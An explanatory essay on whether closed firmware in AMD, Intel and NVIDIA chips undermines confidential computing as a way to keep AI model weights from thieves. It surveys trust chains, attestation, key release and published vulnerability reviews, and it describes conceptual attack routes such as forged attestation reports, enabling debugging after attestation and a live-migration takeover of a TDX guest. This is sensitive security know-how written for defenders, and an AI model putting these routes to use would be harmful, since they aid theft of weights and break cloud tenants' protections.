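# Whether Closed Security Firmware Undermines Confidential Computing for AI Model Weights

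## What confidential computing promises the owner of model weights

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data secret from a computer's operator while the computer processes it. Chipmakers developed it for customers who run sensitive programs on rented machines. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA sell server chips that support it, and Google and Microsoft rent out machines that have them. An AI developer can use confidential computing to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

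The protection depends on firmware, the low-level software that a chipmaker writes and signs for its own chips. Much of this firmware is closed, meaning outsiders cannot read its source code. This dependence is the basis for an argument that confidential computing cannot keep weights from a capable thief. Testing that argument requires knowing what the technology promises and which parts must work for the promise to hold.

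### Why a running model exposes its weights

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, distinguishes data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (crossing a network) and data in use (in the memory of a running program). Ordinary encryption protects model weights at rest and in transit, but not in use. A cloud provider can read the memory of any ordinary virtual machine it hosts, because it runs the hypervisor, the host software that creates virtual machines and allocates their memory.

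A server that is running a model holds the weights in readable form. Inference, the running of a trained model to get an answer, is largely matrix multiplication, and the weights are among the numbers multiplied. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, holds that the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption would let a machine compute on numbers it cannot read, but the paper judges it too immature for inference at scale. *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects homomorphic encryption to solve the problem in the long term but considers today's methods too inefficient for general use. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, explains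 that code and data must also lie unencrypted in the memory of the GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic, while the GPU processes them.

Confidential computing tries to protect that readable copy by keeping it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's own operator and system software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three features of a TEE: the operating system cannot read its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* recounts that early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed purpose-built software. AI servers use a later form, the confidential virtual machine (CVM), which puts a whole virtual machine inside a TEE and runs ordinary software. AMD's version is SEV-SNP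 and Intel's is TDX.

### The parties and what each wants

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to a confidential inference system. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret. The data owner, usually the user, wants to keep prompts and answers secret. The service provider owns the machines and wants to host the model while assuring the other two that it cannot read what belongs to them. None of the three should have to trust the others. This would let the model owner run the model in more places, including a cloud it does not control, an edge site close to users, or a customer's own premises.

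The threat model assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. This covers both a dishonest employee of the provider and a hacker who has taken over the provider's systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the benefit for frontier developers in similar terms: to steal the weights, a thief would have to break the same protections that guard users' queries.

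Some descriptions of the technology claim more protection than its makers do. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in its AI security guide, repeats one vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) claims protection only against "basic physical attacks", such as those using an interposer, a device placed on a bus or memory socket to observe or alter traffic. It puts sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service out of scope. ANSSI notes that the whole scheme also assumes an honest manufacturer and an uncompromised supply chain.

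### One deployment, from storage to GPU

Suppose a developer rents a server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and Intel processors. Google Cloud offers this configuration on its A3 machines, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measures it. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key on its own systems, puts the key in a key service, and uploads only the encrypted file to the provider's storage. If the encryption is weak or the key leaks, anyone who can read that storage can recover the weights. A thief might also copy the encrypted file and wait for a way to decrypt it.

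The provider's hypervisor then starts a confidential virtual machine. The machine gets its own temporary memory key, and an engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts all data written to its private memory. The hypervisor can still shut the machine down, but it cannot read that memory. During launch, the hardware also takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the loaded software. That software is a generic loader that contains no secrets, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit its source code. If the isolation fails, whoever controls the hypervisor could read the weights as soon as the loader decrypts them.

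The GPU has to be part of the protected area because the weights end up on it. It boots in confidential mode, runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and sets up a firewall against the host. Gu and colleagues tested that firewall on an H100 by reading the entire 16-megabyte window through which the host normally reads the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 fields, about 0.02%, returned values, and NVIDIA has not published documentation of what each register does. Gu and colleagues did not show that any of these fields leaks weights, but a real gap in the firewall could let the host's administrator read GPU memory directly. After the GPU boots, its firmware and the driver inside the CVM agree on session keys for their traffic.

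So far the developer has only the provider's word that any of this happened. Bursell, who directs an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, argues in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that a customer who does not trust the operator has no reason to believe the operator's assurance that the program is running in a TEE. Attestation replaces that assurance with a report signed by the chip. The CPU's report contains the measurement of the virtual machine, the processor model and the firmware version, and a chain of certificates links its signature to the CPU's maker.

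The GPU signs its own report. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the signing key. The report holds 64 measurement records. A verifier uses an NVIDIA service to check that the certificates are still valid, then compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA also supplies. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and NVIDIA, note that the CPU and GPU are independent TEEs, so a customer needs evidence from two attestation services unless somebody unifies them. An attacker who could forge the CPU's report could pass off a virtual machine with readable memory as the genuine one. Forging the GPU's report would let the attacker pass off an unprotected device as a protected one and read the weights when they arrived.

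In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the loader sends its attestation report, which includes a temporary public key, to the key service over an encrypted connection. The service verifies the report, encrypts the data key with that public key and sends it back, so that only the machine holding the matching private key can decrypt it. On a GPU server, the remote party can demand the CPU's and GPU's reports together, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

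A mistake at this point gives the data key to whoever submitted the report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a retired loader with a known security flaw. If the developer forgets to withdraw the loader's access, an attacker can start it, exploit the flaw and collect the key. If the key service runs in the developer's account at the same cloud provider, a thief who captures the administrator's login can also edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching a TEE. The developer can avoid that by running the service on its own hardware, or inside the TEE, where the key never leaves protected memory. Either choice adds engineering work and new ways to make mistakes.

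With the key in hand, the loader decrypts the weights inside the CVM. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) therefore argues that the CPU must be an enclave too, because a confidential GPU is little use if the process feeding it handles plaintext weights outside one. The GPU cannot access the CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again under a session key and places them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches them from there, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into its own protected memory. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that without confidential mode an untrusted hypervisor could read such transfers. Without that mode, someone with a bus analyser on the link between CPU and GPU could also read them.

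In servers with several GPUs, data also travels between the GPUs over NVLink connections. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, does not encrypt this data, so someone able to tap the connections could read whatever part of the model passes over them. The later Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink. The H100's memory is also unencrypted, and its protection depends on the firewall and on the difficulty of probing a sealed chip package. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell encrypts its memory, but NVIDIA's white paper does not mention this feature.

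The plans Anthropic published in June 2025 stop short of this full arrangement. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a small trusted loader in a separate virtual machine, which appears to the rest of the server as a "virtual accelerator". Only the loader handles decrypted weights, and it accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which guarantees that several engineers have reviewed them. But some accelerators did not fully support confidential computing, and methods for sharing encrypted host memory with them were not well established. Anthropic said it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. Under that interim arrangement, an intruder who took over the hypervisor could presumably obtain the weights. Anthropic presented the work as an early sketch, so its present systems may differ.

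### What has to work

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. The NCSC calls a component "trusted" when nobody can prove or verify its security, so users have to assume it is trustworthy. This is the reason for the advice to keep the TCB small. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the provider's boot firmware, host operating system and hypervisor. Confidential computing removes these, so the customer depends less on the cloud provider and more on the chipmaker. ANSSI divides what remains into a manufacturer's part, which is the chip and its firmware, and a user-provided part, which is the software inside the virtual machine.

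In practice, this division is less clear. ANSSI reports that cloud providers often put their own early boot code and a virtual security chip inside the customer's virtual machine, beyond the customer's control. Microsoft warns in its Azure documentation that one compromised component inside the TCB might jeopardise the entire system, and a GPU server has two sets of these components. Gu and colleagues stress that the CVM has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks the CVM therefore undermines the GPU's protection even if NVIDIA's part has no flaw.

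The severity of an attack on a TEE depends partly on which of three properties it breaks. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the TEE can read the weights. Integrity means that nobody outside it can alter the computation. Authenticity of reports means that the hardware, firmware and software are what the attestation report lists.

Gu and colleagues found a modest integrity problem on the H100. The driver sends the GPU commands through shared memory and encrypts their contents, but leaves most of the bookkeeping fields readable and changeable. A hostile host could use those fields to reorder, repeat or drop commands, though that alone does not reveal the weights. A more serious integrity failure would reveal them if it let the attacker run code inside the loader and send out the decrypted weights. False attestation reports are perhaps the worst case for a model owner, because the attacker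 does not need to break memory encryption. The key service sends the data key to a machine the attacker chose, and the attacker decrypts the stolen file there.

### The argument against relying on TEEs

Chipmakers assign much of the work described above to security coprocessors, which are small, separate processors inside the chip that run vendor-signed firmware and handle keys, start-up or isolation.

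1. The protection of the weights depends on coprocessor firmware behaving as its maker specifies.
2. People outside the company cannot check that it does.
3. Firmware of this kind has flaws that attackers can exploit.
4. Vendors' patches do not close those flaws in time.
5. Those who want frontier weights can get the access that the flaws require.

Therefore developers cannot rely on TEEs to keep the weights from them.

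TEEs can still be useful even if this conclusion is right. The Confidential Computing Consortium's stated aim, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, is to make reading the contents of a TEE no longer an "economically or logically viable attack". A TEE could achieve that against most thieves and still fail against the few this argument concerns, who have the most to gain and the most to spend.

Premise 1 requires closed firmware that has a role in isolation, keys or attestation, or that an attacker could use to reach components that do. Flaws in other firmware on the chip need not expose the weights. The conclusion seems to follow without premise 2, because if an attacker can reach an unpatched flaw in the firmware that guards the weights, open source code would not protect them. Premise 2 mainly answers the objection that a careful developer could examine the firmware and decide whether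 to trust a given version. It may also support premise 3 if closed code keeps its flaws for longer, but that empirical claim needs its own evidence.

In premise 4, "in time" depends on whether the developer's key service stops accepting the vulnerable firmware before an attacker can use the flaw. Because attestation reports include firmware versions, a developer can in principle refuse its key to machines that have not installed a patch. This helps only against flaws the vendor knows about and can fix, and only while the reports themselves remain authentic.

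Whether premise 5 holds depends heavily on the flaw. ANSSI's list of possible attackers includes another tenant on the same server, an administrator of the host, a person with physical access to the machine, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The premise is easy to satisfy if any paying tenant can exploit the flaw, but if an attacker needs hours alone with an opened server, only people who can get inside the data centre, or who can succeed with a machine of their own, satisfy it.

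## Which closed firmware the promise depends on

A server contains a lot of closed firmware that confidential computing does not need to trust. One example is the UEFI, or BIOS, the motherboard's start-up firmware, which configures memory and devices before any operating system runs. AMD and Intel both place it outside the TCB because a cloud provider may install its own version. A thief who controls the UEFI should therefore gain nothing, as long as a trusted component checks what the UEFI does. AMD and Intel use different components for that check, and NVIDIA's GPUs have a separate set of trusted processors, so premise 1 has to be tested for each company separately.

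### AMD's security processor

AMD's design fits premise 1 most closely. The PSP, which AMD has renamed the AMD Secure Processor, is a small Arm core on the same die as the main cores. It has its own memory and runs firmware that only AMD controls. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, lists the trusted components of SEV-SNP as the hardware, the microcode (updatable low-level code inside the main cores), the PSP's firmware and the CVM's own software image.

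The PSP starts before the main cores, from code in read-only memory that nobody can update. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes the next stages on AMD's EPYC server chips. The read-only code loads a proprietary operating system from a flash chip on the motherboard, and that operating system loads the SEV firmware, which carries out the commands for confidential virtual machines. A signature check guards each stage. On the Zen 3 generation, AMD also encrypts the operating system and the SEV firmware.

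Next, the PSP sets up the memory controllers and fixes the routes that requests for main memory take across the chip. It wakes a main core only after these steps, and that core runs the untrusted UEFI. The UEFI configures the other cores and the attached devices, and notifies the PSP when it finishes.

When the hypervisor requests SEV-SNP, the PSP writes the initial RMP, the table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory. The hardware then checks the table on every access to main memory. The RMP is stored in ordinary main memory, and the entries for its own pages stop the hypervisor from editing it. If the initial entries are wrong, the table can't protect its own pages or the rest of memory.

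The PSP also creates and destroys the CVMs. For each one, it keeps a guest context page containing the CVM's memory encryption key, launch measurement, security policy and the keys the CVM uses to communicate with the PSP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, explains that the PSP encrypts this page and marks it immutable in the RMP, so the hypervisor can neither read nor change it. If the policy's debug bit is set, however, the hypervisor can have the PSP decrypt any part of the CVM's memory. A customer can check this bit in the attestation report and refuse to send secrets if it is set, but the report describes the machine only at the time of the request.

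Finally, the PSP signs the reports. *Parma* (2023), a design for confidential containers, describes how the PSP derives the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the current TCB version. A firmware update therefore changes the key, which should stop a machine with old firmware from passing as an updated one.

The protection of the weights depends on the PSP because it supplies the encryption keys, fills in the RMP and signs the attestation evidence. While the model is running, the memory controller encrypts the data and other hardware checks the RMP, without involving the PSP.

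Not all of this firmware is fully closed. AMD has published source code for the SEV firmware, and Schlüter and colleagues used it to find where the debug bit is stored. The published version was older than the one on their test machine, and it lacked a header file that they had to look for in AMD's other repositories.

### What Intel TDX trusts

Intel's nearest equivalent to the PSP is the Management Engine (ME), now called the Converged Security and Management Engine. The published descriptions of TDX do not indicate that the ME does for TDX what the PSP does for SEV-SNP. According to Schlüter and colleagues, Intel runs the TDX checks on the main cores rather than on a dedicated security coprocessor.

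*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports on a nine-month examination by Google with Intel's cooperation. It lists the trusted computing base as the TDX module, Intel's authenticated code modules, a signing program called the quoting enclave, and the CPU hardware. It does not include Intel's Management Engine.

The chain starts with MCHECK, a program Intel embeds in its microcode updates. MCHECK runs while the BIOS is still in control and inspects the BIOS's settings. Among other things, it confirms that no two physical addresses lead to the same memory, that memory encryption is configured correctly, and that protections against direct memory access by devices are on. It also creates the key that later authenticates reports on their way to the quoting enclave.

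The host's operating system then launches the first of two loaders, an authenticated code module (ACM). Intel describes an ACM as low-level privileged firmware that microcode authenticates before it runs from an internal cache. Every other core on the chip must sit idle while this loader runs, which gives a hostile host less opportunity to interfere. The first loader installs a second, persistent loader in a reserved range of memory that the host cannot reach. The second loader checks Intel's signature on the TDX module and installs the module in the same range. According to Intel's TDX white paper, the processor encrypts this range with a temporary 128-bit key.

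Once running, the TDX module is in effect a second hypervisor between the provider's hypervisor and the CVMs. The provider's hypervisor still schedules the CVMs and allocates memory, but it has to send its requests to the module. The module programs a private encryption key for each CVM into the memory controller. When a CVM requests attestation, the processor produces a local report, and the quoting enclave, which uses Intel's older SGX technology, signs it so that outsiders can verify it.

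So TDX does depend on vendor-signed firmware, though not on a coprocessor. Much of that firmware is open. Intel has released the source of the TDX module and both loaders, along with instructions for a reproducible build of the loaders, so anyone can check that the loaders' source matches the signed file. The module is not small, however. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code, largely for moving CVMs between machines while they run (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*).

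Intel delivers MCHECK encrypted, so outsiders have neither its source nor a readable binary, and three reviews of TDX have had to take it on trust. Aktas and colleagues urged Intel to publish the source in 2023, but it was still unavailable to Swidowski and colleagues, also a Google team, for their 2025 review. Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, note that the security of the module and both loaders relies on MCHECK, which was outside their scope too.

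TDX also depends on trusted firmware outside its own code. Every ACM runs with the privilege needed to reach the reserved memory range. Aktas and colleagues name four ACMs besides the TDX loader that can run on the same generation of processors, including one that guards BIOS updates. A flaw in any of them could do as much damage as a flaw in the loader.

Intel gives each trusted component a security version number, which it raises when it fixes a vulnerability and includes in attestation. For the first loader, the processor records the lowest version that has run since the machine was switched on, so an attacker cannot run an old, flawed loader and then hide it behind a new one. This matters because old components can easily come back. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the BIOS usually carries its own copy of the TDX module. The kernel can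 replace it with a newer one, but the replacement does not survive a reboot.

### The case against the Management Engine

The promise could still depend on the ME even though the TCB list doesn't name it, because "CPU hardware" is a broad entry and premise 1 also counts firmware from which an attacker could reach a trusted component. Aktas and colleagues describe a possible path from the BIOS, which can send voltage commands to the processor's power controller. A drop in voltage at the right moment might make MCHECK misbehave, but they had no hardware to test this on. The ME could conceivably have a path of its own, and none of the three reviews included the ME in its scope.

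However, TDX hardware drops requests from attached devices for a CVM's private memory, regardless of how the host has configured the devices. It also protects the reserved range from such requests. If the ME accesses main memory as other devices do, these defences should apply to it too, although that is an inference from the general design.

Anyone who claims that the ME undermines TDX therefore needs to show both that an attacker can take over the ME and that the ME then gives access to the TDX module, MCHECK or the signing keys. A list of ME vulnerabilities establishes only the first. The claim seems to rest on an analogy with AMD's PSP, but the two designs differ on the second point.

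### Three processors inside an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's patents and white papers leave much of its GPU firmware undocumented. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100's design by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, watching which parts of the GPU it communicated with, and comparing the results with the patents. They could not observe the GPU's internal processors directly, so some of the roles they assign to them are inferences.

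Three of those processors matter most:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) boots early and checks the signatures on the firmware that starts the next processor.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the CVM.
- SEC2, the Secure Processor, appears to set up the protected region of GPU memory, sign attestation reports and wipe memory before reuse. It also decrypts some of the incoming data.

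They start in that order, according to an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum. Some boards have a separate Microchip controller that starts before all three and checks the FSP's firmware alongside the FSP's own read-only code.

Unusually, the GSP's firmware comes bundled with the driver, so the CVM supplies it. The driver places two files in unprotected shared memory and sends the FSP their location. The FSP copies the first file into the GPU, checks NVIDIA's signature and lets it run. The first file then loads and checks the second, which contains the GSP's main software. A hostile host can tamper with the files in shared memory, but altered files should fail the signature check.

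The GSP and the driver then open an encrypted session and agree on a master secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from that secret: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, which move bulk data in and out of the GPU. The copy engines use separate keys for each direction and a separate counter for each channel, so an attacker who records an encrypted transfer cannot usefully resend it.

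It is unclear which processor holds the GPU's identity key, its most sensitive secret. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as responsible for attestation and as the only processor with access to the key, while a 2023 NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the FSP. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference does not matter for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is right for a customer deciding whether to trust the GPU as a whole, but the difference matters more when someone finds a flaw in one of them, because outsiders cannot then tell whether the key is at risk.

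The path that carries the weights is also one of the hardest to inspect. Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of data path between the CVM and the GPU and tested five. On those five, the driver and the GPU encrypt or sign the main contents. Besides the exposed command fields described earlier, the signal that a memory wipe has finished is unprotected in shared memory, where a host could alter it. The sixth path belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and carries user data and model weights. Closed NVIDIA software inside the CVM does most of the processing on that path, so the researchers could only reason about how the protection should work. This software handles the weights in readable form and is as closed as the firmware, though it is not firmware itself.

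### Why the GPU needs a sound CPU TEE

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes confidential GPUs as paired with CPU TEEs. The CVM handles the decrypted weights, configures the GPU, and runs the driver that holds the master secret, from which an attacker could derive every session key. The program that checks the GPU's attestation report may run in the same CVM, and a thief who controlled the CVM could make the program accept any GPU.

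A secure GPU therefore does not protect against an attack such as TEE.fail, which extracts keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP using equipment that costs under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The CPU and GPU may also become more closely linked, as Intel regards today's bounce buffers as an interim step towards TDX Connect, a hardware channel that will let CVMs communicate directly with accelerators.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out who must trust whom in such a deployment. The platform operator runs the host, rolls out its firmware and launches the CVMs. The model owner trusts the operator to launch the service correctly and keep it available, but not with unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. A separate "CC software provider" is trusted to implement the confidential-computing software correctly and patch it. The table of parties has no entry for the chipmaker that signs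 the firmware, although every arrangement in the table relies on that chipmaker.

The same document excludes side channels, all physical attacks, vulnerable inference code inside the CVM, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Its promise is narrower than the one in NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell, and a model owner would be wise to plan on the narrower one.

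### The components compared

| Component | Task | Secrets held | Source published? | Signer | Version in attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD PSP | Starts the chip, sets up the RMP, creates CVMs, signs reports | Chip-unique secrets, report-signing key, CVM memory keys | In part: an older version of the SEV firmware | AMD | Yes |
| Intel MCHECK | Checks the BIOS's settings | Creates the key that authenticates local reports | No | Intel | Yes, through the processor's security version |
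| Intel TDX loaders | Verify and install the TDX module | None in the persistent loader | Yes | Intel | Yes |
| Intel TDX module | Manages CVMs and programs their memory keys | Can read CVM memory | Yes | Intel | Yes |
| Intel ME/CSME | None listed for TDX | None listed for TDX | No | Intel | Not among the listed TDX components |
| NVIDIA FSP | Boots early and checks the GSP's firmware | Uncertain; possibly the identity key | No | NVIDIA | Through GPU-wide firmware version and hashes |
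| NVIDIA GSP | Manages the GPU and agrees session keys | Master secret and session keys | No | NVIDIA | Through GPU-wide firmware version and hashes |
| NVIDIA SEC2 | Sets up protected memory and probably signs reports | Probably the identity key; some session keys | No | NVIDIA | Through GPU-wide firmware version and hashes |

The last column is limited in every row because a version number identifies only the firmware that the chip loaded. If an attacker later hijacks that firmware through an unknown flaw, the report still shows the approved version.

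### If one component fails

An attacker who controls the PSP needs nothing else, because they could turn on debugging after attestation and have the PSP decrypt the CVM's memory, or make it sign a false report and collect the data key on another machine. Stealing the chip's secrets could be nearly as useful. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root seed behind the signing key on one EPYC generation using only software. Whoever holds that seed can presumably derive the key for any firmware version, including versions the machine has never installed.

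On Intel, the damage depends more on which component fails. A compromised TDX module can read the memory of any CVM on the machine. A compromised loader, or any other compromised ACM, can tamper with the module to gain the same access. The persistent loader holds no secrets, but it could install a counterfeit module. A flaw in MCHECK might let the BIOS give the module's reserved memory a second address that the host could use to reach it. That attack requires control of the BIOS during start-up, which a dishonest cloud provider has and another tenant normally does not. The quoting enclave cannot access a CVM's memory, but an attacker with its signing key could obtain the data key by vouching for a fake CVM.

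Under the published design, an attacker who compromises the ME gains none of these things. The same is true of the BIOS, as long as MCHECK catches every dangerous setting.

On the GPU, an attacker who controls the GSP gains access to the master secret. The host can already see the bounce buffers, so with the keys derived from it, the host could decrypt the weights as they passed through. An attacker who controls the FSP could start altered GSP firmware, with the same result. If the patents describe SEC2 correctly, an attacker who controls it could forge the GPU's report or leave the protected memory region open to the host.

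None of these components backs up another, so a thief needs only one serious flaw on either chip. With a confidential GPU, security depends on NVIDIA's firmware in addition to AMD's or Intel's.

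## What it means that firmware cannot be audited

According to premise 2, people outside the company cannot check whether its firmware behaves as specified. This might be because the source code is secret, the program is encrypted, or only a few invited reviewers have read the code. Each case leaves a model owner with a different amount of evidence, but none means the firmware is flawed.

### Degrees of secrecy

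Closed source is the mildest obstacle, because the chipmaker still ships a compiled program that outsiders can copy and study. Schlüter and colleagues did this with the closed start-up firmware of an AMD server motherboard. They first replaced a module their machine didn't need with their own, which wrote a pattern to the motherboard's two-digit diagnostic display to confirm that it ran. Later, they used leftover debugging text to find the module that sends commands to the PSP. This kind of study is slow and gives an incomplete picture.

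Outsiders usually can't audit encrypted firmware, such as MCHECK and much of the PSP's firmware on Zen 3 chips, because they can't disassemble it without the key.

A chipmaker can also show its source code only to a few reviewers it chooses. Everyone else then depends on how good those reviewers are, how long they had, and what they publish.

Publishing the source goes further, but readers cannot confirm that it matches the firmware on the chip unless the build is reproducible. A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the source and get, bit for bit, the file that the vendor signed.

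Both open and closed firmware can contain flaws or deliberate backdoors. A backdoor can be as small as a missing check, and a reviewer who notices that the check is missing may be unable to tell whether someone left it out on purpose. The reviews described below report vulnerabilities and do not allege sabotage.

### What attestation can and cannot settle

An attestation report identifies the firmware a chip is running but does not evaluate it, so it is no substitute for an audit. The security blog Unmitigated Risk makes the same point about the TPM, an older security chip whose reports let a verifier see what had booted but not "whether what booted was good".

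When Swidowski and colleagues examined Intel's TDX module in 2025, for example, the latest production release contained a flaw that let a hostile hypervisor completely take over certain CVMs. A customer who checked the attestation report of a fully updated machine would have seen a genuine Intel signature and the correct version number, which was the newest available.

The signature check can also fail. An AMD advisory describes a faulty check in the read-only code that loads microcode updates on chips including several generations of EPYC processors. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could use the flaw to load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP. Customers had to take it on trust that the code in those chips would allow only AMD's microcode to run.

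Reports can also become outdated. Swidowski and colleagues note that if the provider updates Intel's microcode on a running machine, the change does not appear in attestation until the quoting enclave restarts, and the CVM receives no signal to request a new report. They also stress that Intel's infrastructure only confirms that a report came from a genuine Intel platform. The customer must decide whether the report's contents are good enough, and for closed firmware the customer has little information beyond a version number and a list of known flaws.

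### Where AMD, Intel and NVIDIA stand

AMD (2023) announced that it had published the source code for SEV, the technology behind its confidential virtual machines. In the same press release, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich described the published code more narrowly, and more accurately, as "portions of their security firmware". AMD labelled the code *SEV FW source corresponds to Genoa SEV FW version 1.55.25*, and Genoa is the fourth generation of EPYC. Schlüter and colleagues' test machine was a generation newer and ran version 1.55.44.

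The release covers the program on the PSP that carries out SEV commands, but not the PSP's read-only boot code or the main cores' microcode. Under the licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces in full, people may copy and modify the code to evaluate it for use with AMD hardware, but AMD accepts no contributions. Anonymous readers commenting on Phoronix's *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source* complained that build scripts and header files were missing and that nobody could run a modified version without AMD's signature. Reader comments are weak evidence, but Schlüter and colleagues also found a header file missing. Outsiders can therefore read AMD's SEV firmware source for one version on one generation, but they apparently have no way to match that source to the signed file.

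Intel has opened more of the code that TDX depends on. The TDX module and both loaders are public, and the loaders have reproducible builds. But Swidowski and colleagues call MCHECK's operation "undocumented, closed source, and complex".

NVIDIA's firmware for the FSP, GSP and SEC2 is closed, and the reviews by Google and Microsoft covered CPUs only.

Premise 2 therefore holds for MCHECK and NVIDIA's firmware, holds in part for AMD's, and mostly fails for the TDX module and its loaders. It still holds for a whole server, because a developer cannot inspect everything the weights depend on with any combination of these chips.

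### What reviewers with source access found

Forshaw (2022) describes Google's review of the PSP on third-generation EPYC chips, for which AMD gave the team access to the source code. Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration* describes how two Google security teams worked with AMD's staff for several months. Tom's Hardware put the total at 19 vulnerabilities. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) lists among its findings a memory error that leaked private data, a storage key that the firmware reused, and an attack that degraded the RMP. Schlüter and colleagues later switched on a CVM's debug mode after it had passed attestation, an idea they credit to Google's review.

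Google then reviewed Intel's TDX 1.0, and Aktas and colleagues found 10 confirmed vulnerabilities in its pre-release source code (Google Project Zero, 2023). One could let an attacker run code with the privileges of an authenticated code module, which would have compromised every CVM on the machine. According to SecurityWeek, only two of the ten were memory-safety errors and most were logic errors. Intel fixed all the confirmed issues before releasing the production processors. Cohen and Eads (2023), in *Securing the Unseen*, count more than 30 CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) and confirmed issues across the AMD and Intel reviews.

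Hania and colleagues at Microsoft then spent four months examining 29 possible lines of attack on TDX 1.5 and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three broke TDX's security guarantee to customers. In one, a hostile host could create its own CVM, export it through the new live migration feature, rewrite the exported record to match a victim's CVM, and import it again. The TDX module would then issue a genuine signed report for the altered CVM, and the victim's key service would send it the secrets. Intel changed the design so that an attacker could no longer alter the relevant field during migration.

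When Google returned in 2025, it still found a way to take over a CVM through the same feature. During a migration, the TDX module imports the CVM's settings in stages and checks that debugging is off. The host can interrupt the import between stages. Swidowski and colleagues showed that a hostile host could use that pause to call the function that sets up a new CVM. In that call, the host requested debugging and put an invalid value in a later field. The call failed, but the debug setting stayed in place, and the module didn't check it again when the import resumed. The host could then read the migration key and use it to read the CVM's memory.

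After Microsoft's review, Intel had added a check that an imported CVM's owner allowed migration. Google's attack passed the import checks and changed the settings afterwards. The attack only affected CVMs with migration enabled, a setting the attestation report shows, and Google had never enabled live migration in production. Four lesser vulnerabilities let an attacker read parts of the TDX module's own memory. CRN, a trade publication, reported that the review also identified 35 less critical weaknesses, bugs and potential improvements.

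In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced several more vulnerabilities in TDX firmware. A privileged attacker on the host could use them to bypass attestation checks or decrypt a CVM's memory. Google had already updated its own servers.

These reviews are good evidence that source access helps experts find serious flaws, because they found some each time. The reviews also suggest that a completed review does not guarantee security, since Intel keeps adding code and two expert teams found different ways to break the same feature. A model owner should presumably assume that firmware nobody outside the vendor has read contains similar flaws.

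Google and Microsoft, the reviewers, also rent out confidential virtual machines (CVMs), so they have the skill and the motive to get the firmware fixed. But confidential computing treats the cloud provider as a possible attacker, so a developer who wants to hide weights from Google learns about the firmware partly from Google. Schlüter and colleagues point out the related problem that cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the patch. In the 2025 review, Google knew of the migration flaw months before Intel's disclosure date of February 2026. Google says that no customer was exposed. Customers can check the migration setting in their CVMs' attestation reports, but most flaws leave no such record.

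### Why flaw counts partly measure openness

Chipmakers use flaw counts in their marketing. In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) states that between 2023 and 2025 AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel in confidential-computing firmware and seven times as many in root-of-trust firmware. Intel also states that, for processors released since 2023, outside researchers found ten flaws in AMD platforms and one in Intel's.

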